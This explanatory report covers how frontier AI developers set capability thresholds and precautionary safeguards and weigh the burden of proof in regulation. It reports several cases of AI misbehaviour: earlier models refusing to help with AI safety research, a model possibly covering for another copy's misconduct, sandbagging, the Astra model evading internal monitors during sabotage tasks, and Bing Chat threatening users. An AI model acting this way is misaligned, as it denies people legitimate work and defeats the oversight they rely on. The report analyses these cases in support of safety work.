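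Company reports already draw on government tests. Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.6 that the UK AI Security Institute had often seen earlier models refuse to take part in AI safety research, and that the new model refused less. METR objected that nobody had explained the change, then withdrew the objection after receiving a private explanation. That explanation may have been good, but readers know only that it satisfied METR.

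A reviewer can be skilled, unpaid and fully informed and still share the developer's assumptions. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, it was unlikely to automate other dangerous research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably right and asked for an argument to support it, but did not investigate closely because it lacked expertise in weapons and hacking. A second group of AI researchers would probably have stopped at the same point. Someone who has worked on weapons programmes would add more, because she might have seen straight away whether the comparison holds. The National Academies committee on AI and biology had, in a sense, a similar gap. It knew the biology well, but a tool it had listed turned out to do more than the committee's reasoning allowed.

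### Whether AI can help with reviewing

Results so far are discouraging for using AI models to review risk reports, an obvious option because human reviewers are scarce and models are cheap to run. The models have done poorly at the kind of judgement that matters most. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60 percent is about 10 points either way, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

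The same generation of models has proved famous theorems, so a general lack of intelligence does not explain the difficulty. A proof is either right or wrong, so training can reward a model for getting it right. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a safety proposal is promising, and judging by the 77 percent figure, people seem to disagree with the experts' labels almost a quarter of the time.

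Reviewing a risk report also differs somewhat from choosing between proposals, because much of the work is closer to checking. A model can compare every number in a summary with the underlying data, and might well have found that only 15 of 16 employees had answered the question. It can also list an argument's unstated assumptions or redo its calculations. A person can confirm any problem the model reports, so a false alarm takes only a few minutes to dismiss. But if the model reports no problems, the developer still has to estimate how likely it was to find one that existed.

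If the model comes from the company under review, a further problem is that two models with similar training may miss the same things, or one might cover for the other. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade much of Opus 4.6's behaviour in tests where a misaligned model might overlook another copy's misconduct. It also scanned training tasks automatically for any that reward seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, and staff gave those a basic manual check. METR recommended using several different models for important checks of this kind and having people verify their judgements.

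## What developers do when they cannot rule a capability out

A developer can run tests, pay for a trial, consult experts and still not know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic was in that position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it released the model with the protections required for a model that had crossed the threshold. Protections that a developer applies before anyone has shown the capability are called *precautionary safeguards*. OpenAI has since used them several times, and Google DeepMind and Meta have written related ideas into their policies.

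### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below this threshold. But *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Sonnet 3.7 had already improved somewhat on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

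Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tasks. Some outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. The trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon also suggested that Opus 4 was more capable. None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4, but Anthropic could no longer argue that the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic could still argue this for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model tested at about the same time.

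The result depended on the burden of proof. Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it, so doubt was enough to trigger them. Anthropic presented applying them as voluntary caution, because the policy also allowed a higher standard than the company was sure it needed, but under a strict reading of the policy, the company had little choice.

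This burden of proof dated from October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that each model was far from the thresholds. Anthropic made the change because fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The drawback is that outsiders cannot look up in advance which result would lead to which decision.

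### What the ASL labels mean

ASL stands for *AI Safety Level*, and since October 2024 it has referred to a set of protections rather than a kind of model. ASL-2, the baseline for all of Anthropic's earlier models, included training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and theft by sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

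The main addition for Opus 4 was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that check what users type and what Opus 4 writes and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. Anthropic defined which uses were prohibited, which were acceptable but close to the prohibited ones, and which were clearly harmless. It then had an AI model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, they covered only biological weapons.

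The biosecurity specialists Anthropic consulted thought AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with long projects that need many exchanges. The company therefore concentrated on preventing *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards whatever the question. It did not try to stop people from learning single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. If a few isolated answers were enough to help an attacker, these protections would be focused on the wrong threat.

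Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, ran slower and more thorough checks on past conversations, and allowed vetted organisations exemptions for legitimate research. It introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a thief would need more than a day to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives the security team time to notice.

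### The level above, and the way back down

Anthropic's policy also required it to check that any model released under ASL-3 did not need ASL-4, a stricter standard. The company determined that Opus 4 did not need it. Two months earlier, it had added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, and had said that models reaching this threshold would need more than ASL-3.

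Precautionary safeguards let a developer put off the difficult judgement of whether a model has one dangerous capability, but the developer still has to rule out the more dangerous capability at the next level. If Anthropic had also been unable to rule out the higher threshold, it could not have released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections alone.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It set no deadline and named no test that would settle the question. By July 2026 the company planned to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections over time, which made a provisional measure for one model a standing commitment.

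### OpenAI: from doubt to a finding in 25 days

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model is *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and *Critical* if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

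In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice create a biological threat. A month later it released the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model was below the High threshold. Uncertainty was enough to justify adding safeguards to a system on OpenAI's own servers, but the company needed to rule the capability out before releasing gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

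OpenAI took the same approach to hacking in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence. In August, tests of GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility that it was Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

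Over the next few weeks OpenAI gathered better evidence, which it published on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. During this test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, when a well-defended browser opened a file, Astra took over the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

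OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. This still took some inference, because the published examples cover far fewer than "many" critical systems, but much less than Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. OpenAI could resolve its doubt within a month because testers can attack real software. Anthropic had no comparable way to find out whether a novice could make a weapon.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but in practice it halted some of the work. Partly because of the earlier intrusion at Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview*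 (2026).

### Google DeepMind's early alarms

Anthropic and OpenAI acted when they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold. Google DeepMind tries to act earlier by setting an *alert threshold* below each critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the alert threshold as a way to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches that threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually include new safeguards.

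Developers should set an alert further below the dangerous level when progress is faster or assessments are further apart. In an invented example, experts consider a model dangerous at 80 points on a test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the developer carries out a full assessment every four months. Scores can rise by 20 points between assessments, so the alert has to be at 60 or below. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the alert has to drop to 40. Google DeepMind therefore allows itself to test more often or adjust the alert when progress speeds up.

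An alert of this kind assumes fairly steady progress, and the sudden jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 is a reason not to count on that. Anthropic once used a numerical margin of its own: its tests were supposed to cover models trained with six times as much effective compute. It admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, and then dropped the number because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely.

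Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But it means that reaching the threshold commits the company only to an investigation, and outsiders cannot tell whether an adjustment was justified or just convenient unless the company publishes its reasons.

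### Four policies compared

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in force since April 2026, has the most specific trigger of the four. A model first attempts simple hacking challenges. If it has at least a 75 percent chance of solving the challenges in any category within ten tries, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and does not deploy it as planned until it has completed harder, more realistic tests. The trigger is sensitive because a model needs only a 13 percent success rate per try to meet it, assuming every try is independent and equally likely to succeed.

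The table compares the latest policy versions described here, which date from July 2026 for Anthropic, April 2026 for Google DeepMind and Meta, and April 2025 for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence triggers action? | A judgement on all the evidence, with no fixed tests | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then a judgement on all the evidence | An alert based on tests, expert assessment or other information | Test results, including the 75 percent trigger for hacking |
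| Can theory alone do so? | In part: for AI research, an expected doubling of progress counts as well as an observed one | In part: a forecast that a model will become Critical calls for safeguards | It can prompt an assessment | It can prompt new tests, but rarely a rating |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
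| What lifts a restriction? | A strong argument that the risk is contained, though ASL-3 protections stay | Evidence that the model is below the threshold, or that safeguards are sufficient | Evidence that the model is far from the critical level, or that safeguards make the risk acceptable | Harder tests that the model fails, or safeguards that lower the risk to "moderate" |

At all four companies, theory mainly determines what to test for. Analysts work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the company designs tests around that account. The company then usually needs a reason specific to the model before restricting it, even if that reason is only a rising score or an expert's unease. This fits METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared twelve policies and found that most check thresholds against test results. A purely theoretical case, like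 the one against mirror bacteria, would be unlikely to trigger a restriction at any of the four companies.

A developer can lift a ban on release by adding safeguards, even if it has learned nothing new about what the model can do. It would normally need evidence that the model is less capable than it feared before removing those safeguards.

Developers may also loosen a restriction because of what other companies do. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind takes into account what other public models can already do. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if comparisons with other developers play a major part in the decision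 to go ahead.

### How OpenAI promotes a risk from research to tracking

Before a threshold can trigger anything, a company has to decide which capabilities deserve one. OpenAI keeps a list of *tracked categories*, with thresholds and required safeguards, and a list of *research categories*, which it studies because they might contribute to severe harm. To move from research to tracking, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

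- *Plausible:* someone can identify a chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm would reach OpenAI's definition of severe.
- *Net new:* nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

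A theoretical argument can meet the first criterion and help with several others, but it cannot make a capability measurable, which is a serious gap for dangers that nobody can safely test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It said it would prioritize research on nuclear risks because they would probably be substantially more severe than radiological ones. A capability can therefore be left without formal thresholds because it is hard to study, even if the harm would be severe.

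The research list still creates some obligations for OpenAI. It includes *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing badly in a test. If OpenAI finds that a model does this, it is supposed to use a test method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI also requires an extra report on safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model is rated High or Critical in any tracked category.

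### What precautionary safeguards buy

The main benefit of safeguards is that a developer can release a model while it continues testing. Anthropic noted that determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial like Active Site's before every release would rarely release anything. If a model released with safeguards turns out to be dangerous, most users will never have had access to the dangerous capability.

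Precautionary safeguards also give a company practice. Anthropic was not yet certain it needed its classifiers, but it wanted to find their faults early. Outsiders found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then fixed.

This protection has drawbacks even if the model is harmless. Classifiers block some legitimate requests and use extra computing. For Astra and its other advanced models, OpenAI set up automatic monitoring that alerts staff to signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate users more often at launch than it intended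 in the long run.

Safeguards do not resolve whether the model has the capability, and their effectiveness is also uncertain. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch it. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it released Astra, but OpenAI reported that the model could sometimes avoid detection by the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

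### Thresholds that move

Critics worry that companies will redefine thresholds as their models approach them. Companies have changed their safety policies many times. In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, a week before the date covered by the risk report in which it had to apply that threshold.

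The July revision shows how much a definition can matter. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI's help, but with that help it has kept the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but it has not crossed the threshold under the revised wording, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect it. This reasoning is coherent, but it also favours the company, and METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold anyway.

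The biggest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Its new policy separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delaying if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they have all shown that they have strong protections.

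Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. This is a better defense against the charge of breaking a promise than against the worry about incentives. If a company can revise a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders should rely on it less when predicting what the company will do.

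OpenAI drew similar criticism in April 2025 when it removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as the company no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI replied that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with misuse through its product rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. Google DeepMind has kept an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation, so the evidence apparently did not require OpenAI to remove the category.

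Some revisions make a policy stricter. Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now generally asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which covers more models. Companies also learn that some thresholds were badly drawn, and these should be changed even if that makes the policy less consistent over time. A fair test of a revision is whether the company made it before seeing results that would have met the old threshold. Companies could make this easy to check by applying both the old and the new wording to the next model and publishing both results.

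### When doubt never ends

A developer's doubt about a capability can also become permanent. Once the developer has applied safeguards, it has less reason to pay for an expensive trial. Finding that the model is dangerous would change little, and finding that it is harmless might not change much either if a more capable model is due in a few months. Anthropic partly addressed this criticism by stating a condition for removing the protections from Opus 4, and OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra quickly. But Astra's case involved software, and in biology the doubt may last for years.

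Keeping safeguards in place indefinitely can be reasonable if newer models are more capable and the safeguards are easy to maintain, since this may take less effort than repeatedly checking whether they are needed. The more serious problem is that readers can't tell from "cannot rule out" whether a developer considers a capability 3 percent likely or 90 percent likely. OpenAI has also described earlier models both as ones it "treated as" High and as ones it "assessed" at High, which makes it hard to tell a precaution from a finding. A developer could avoid this by publishing a rough probability and naming the result that would change its mind.

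### The same company on both sides

At all four companies, the people who decide whether a model is dangerous work for the business that wants to sell it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's policy is not much of a commitment, partly because it requires so little about the level of assurance, and notes that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was still working this out while it had a model that might be Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the planned changes in August.

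The decisions on Opus 4 and Astra are some evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, since both companies reached the more expensive conclusion about what their models could do. But each company also had to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough to release the model. An outside check matters most for that judgement, because commercial interest favours only one answer, that the safeguards are good enough.

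The companies have begun to allow such checks. At Anthropic, the Trust can request reviews, and the company shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects of the assessments. Those subjects cover the judgement that most needs checking, but the assessors arrived more than two months after Astra's release.

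Under all of these arrangements, the company still makes the decision. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Until third parties do this, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer will decide whether Anthropic's argument is strong enough.

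## How strong the evidence must be to proceed, restrict or verify

How strong an argument has to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A reviewer who sees a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous might reasonably release it if the worst outcome is a wave of spam, but hold it back on equally strong evidence if the worst outcome is an epidemic.

### The decision threshold

Suppose that restricting a model costs C, mostly in lost sales and lost benefits to users, and that this cost is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing the model costs nothing if it is harmless and L if it is dangerous. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, releasing it has an *expected cost* of p × L, which is the average cost over many decisions like this one. Restricting is cheaper when

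p × L > C

and dividing both sides by L gives

p > C/L

Restricting has a lower expected loss than proceeding when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds C/L. This ratio is the *decision threshold*. It differs from a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do.

In an invented case, restricting a model costs $1 billion (C), and proceeding costs $50 billion if the model is dangerous (L), so the decision threshold is C/L, or 2 percent. A reviewer puts the probability of danger (p) at 5 percent, after allowing for the chance that the argument for the danger is unsound. Proceeding then has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for restricting. She should restrict the model, even though she is 95 percent sure that it is harmless. Evidence can therefore justify a restriction even when it is too weak to convince a scientist that the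 model is dangerous.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, its own threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, the developer would release the model and the public would want it restricted, even if both had judged the evidence correctly.

### When a test is worth its cost

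The reviewer can also test the model before deciding. Suppose a test costs $200 million and flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. She will restrict the model if the test flags it and release it otherwise.

The chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14 percent, so restricting after a positive result adds 0.14 × 1,000 = 140 to the expected loss. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, which adds 0.005 × 50,000 = 250. The test itself adds 200, for a total of 590. This is less than the expected loss of 1,000 from restricting or 2,500 from proceeding, so verifying is the best choice.

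The *value of information* is the expected saving from running a test before deciding. Here the best choice without a test costs 1,000. If the reviewer runs the test first, the expected cost after it is 390, so the information is worth 610 and the reviewer should pay up to that much for the test.

A weaker test can be worthless because it cannot change her decision. If it catches only 50 percent of dangerous models, a negative result lowers the probability of danger from 5 percent to 2.8 percent, which is still above the 2 percent threshold, so she should restrict the model whatever the result. If she released the model after a negative result, her expected loss would be 1,570, which is worse than restricting without any test. In this case, a test has to catch about 65 percent of dangerous models before a negative result can justify release, and about 73 percent before the test is worth running.

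Even a good test can be a waste of money if the reviewer is already confident enough to decide without it. The following table uses the 90 percent test.

| Probability of danger | Cost of proceeding | Cost of restricting | Cost of testing first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 1,000 | 329 | Proceed |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 358 | Test |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 590 | Test |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 880 | Test |
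| 20% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,460 | Restrict |

Testing has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.7 and 12 percent. Without a test, someone who put that probability at 1 percent would release the model, while someone who put it at 10 percent would restrict it. If a test is available, both should prefer to use it. People who disagree about the danger by a factor of ten can therefore still agree to verify, as long as they roughly agree about the losses from each choice and the quality of the test.

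They also have to decide whether to keep the model restricted during the test. If losses build up evenly over a year, a month of restriction causes a loss of about 83, while a month of availability causes an expected loss of about 208, so the model should stay restricted.

### What moves the threshold

The simple formula assumes that the loss from a dangerous release is fixed. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to notice misuse and withdraw the model before most of the damage happens. If this would limit the loss to 10,000, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and at a 5 percent probability of danger the developer should release the model. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so for them the loss stays at 50,000 and the threshold at 2 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify offering a model as a service but not publishing its weights.

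A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so publishing now gives up the chance to decide later with better evidence. If a much better test is a few months away, that is a reason to wait even when p is slightly below the threshold.

Partial safeguards often have a lower expected cost than either release without safeguards or full restriction. Suppose that filters and monitoring cost 100 and prevent 80 percent of the loss. At a 5 percent probability, they bring the expected cost to 100 + 0.05 × 10,000, or 600. They are worth adding at any probability above 0.25 percent, and full restriction is cheaper only above 9 percent. At 5 percent, adding the 90 percent test lowers the expected cost from 600 to 476 if the developer restricts the model fully after a positive result and keeps the safeguards after a negative one.

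But safeguards also make the test less valuable, because a mistaken release does less damage. The test's information is worth 610 without them and 324 with them. A developer may therefore be right to skip an expensive test, provided that the safeguards actually prevent 80 percent of the loss.

Some tests are themselves dangerous. The 90 percent test saves 410 after its own cost. If an accident during the test would be as bad as a dangerous release, the test is therefore worth running only when the chance of an accident is below about 0.8 percent. A harmless substitute avoids that risk but probably catches fewer dangerous models, and if it catches too few, its result can't change the decision. Codebreaking research has a similar problem because someone could steal a working attack, which is one argument for the pause the NSA reportedly requested.

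Rivals' progress reduces what a restriction can prevent. If there is a 60 percent chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, holding this one back prevents only 40 percent of the expected loss, and the threshold for restricting it rises from 2 to 5 percent. However, if every developer reasons this way about the others, they may all release their models and cause the full loss. A government wouldn't have to adjust for rivals if it could bind every developer, but no government can. In August 2026, the White House left open models out of its framework for AI companies. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never going to suit Kimi K3 or Qwen, two open models from China (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

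### What people disagree about when they argue over the burden of proof

Debates about AI regulation tend to be about the *burden of proof*, meaning which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Much of that debate is about p, C and L, though people rarely give figures for them.

The clearest example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, sent a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. She supported rules against "demonstrable risks" but found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted that risk with misinformation and discrimination, which were already doing harm.

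Lofgren also argued that C was high. The bill would have made developers liable for what other people did with their models, so she expected them to stop releasing open models, which smaller companies rely on. In a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that the bill would prevent little, because someone in another state could publish a modified model and Californians could download it. That objection would hold even if the models were certainly dangerous. They therefore preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

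Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August that the methods for understanding AI safety risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in ArcaMax's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*). That is a good reason not to base legal liability on tests that nobody has standardised. But if the tests are immature, they would often miss a dangerous capability, so a lack of evidence for one is less reassuring.

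Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, though he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". People often remember the veto as a demand for proof of harm because of that line, but the "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems that he found missing sounds more like a forecast than a record of injuries. His main practical objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. In terms of the formula, he thought the bill would prevent less of L than its supporters expected. He did not specify how much evidence would have been enough.

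In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that leading AI experts had helped to write it. Their help is evidence that the bill deserved attention, but we cannot infer from it how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Missing evidence as a reason to regulate

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave a more developed reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner,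 because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence.

They also argue that the existing evidence is biased towards reassurance. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down hazards if the record could later help someone sue them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, and nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

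Who bears the burden of proof affects how much evidence is produced. If a government has to prove danger before it can act, a developer has a reason not to run the test that might prove it. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to run tests, but also a reason to choose easy ones. External review can partly correct for easy tests, but reviewers can't assess a test that nobody ran.

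Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't show that any particular request is wrong, since an honest sceptic would also ask for more evidence.

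The paper is more persuasive in arguing that its process rules are much less burdensome than a ban. The two sides are closer here than the dispute over SB 1047 suggests, since Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the bill's reporting requirements and supported its protections for whistleblowers. The table of costs would lead us to expect this agreement, because people with very different estimates of the danger can all benefit from information that is easy to obtain. But a process rule, like any other test, has value only if the information it produces could change what someone does. A register of models would fail that standard, as the 50 percent test does, if no official had the skill or the power to act on it.

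### What counts as evidence, and whether the probability means anything

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, counts historical comparisons, simulations and scientific reasoning as evidence, as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would do great damage. The example supports the general point but makes predicting harm without observing it look easier than it usually is. The physicists of 1945 had measured how the main parts of the process worked, and they still tested the bomb before they used it. With AI and biology, often nobody has measured the steps that matter most.

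The report also shows how quickly p can change. It found that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown in the three months between its draft and its final version in June 2025. A legislator who correctly judged the evidence too weak in August 2024 would have needed to reassess it within a year.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had earlier joined 16 other researchers in a statement, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. The formula partly supports this, because a policy that costs more has a higher threshold. But the threshold also falls as the loss the policy would prevent grows. A policy that costs ten times as much as another and prevents a loss a hundred times as large needs less evidence.

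The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues. They say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, nobody can compare p with C/L.

The objection is partly right. When serious people's estimates range from 0.01 percent to 50 percent, users of the formula can get whatever answer they want, and the arithmetic makes that answer look more objective than it is. But people who decline to estimate p still have to make the decision. With the costs in the invented case, anyone who releases the model is acting as if p were below 2 percent, even if they never name a number. They also don't need to know p exactly, only which side of the threshold it is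 on, or that it lies in the wide range where testing is cheapest.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing about machines that exceed people at everything, a much vaguer danger than most of those that developers test for. That danger has no past record, but for more specific ones a reviewer can calibrate against trials of novices in laboratories, forecasts that researchers have scored and hacking tests on real software. These are of limited help in estimating how often a terrorist would succeed. According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers not to commit themselves on the basis of speculative estimates. That advice fits well with cheap, reversible measures, including the process rules that Casper and colleagues want.

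The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that fits the same formula, since acting early risks incurring C unnecessarily and waiting risks incurring L. The 2025 edition also warned, in a passage that the California report reproduces, that capabilities might increase suddenly, so verification helps only if it finishes before the capability spreads. For example, a six-month trial would finish too late to inform a decision about a model whose weights will be public in two months.

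### What governments have required

The US Commerce Department considered this question for open-weight models in July 2024. According to Lofgren's letter to Wiener, it concluded that the government should not restrict access to such models at that time but should actively monitor them for emerging risks. This makes sense if p was well below the threshold and officials could act in time once it rose. But if monitoring shows six months after a model's release that it is dangerous, it is too late to restrict that model, though the finding can still help defenders prepare and inform the decision on the next one.

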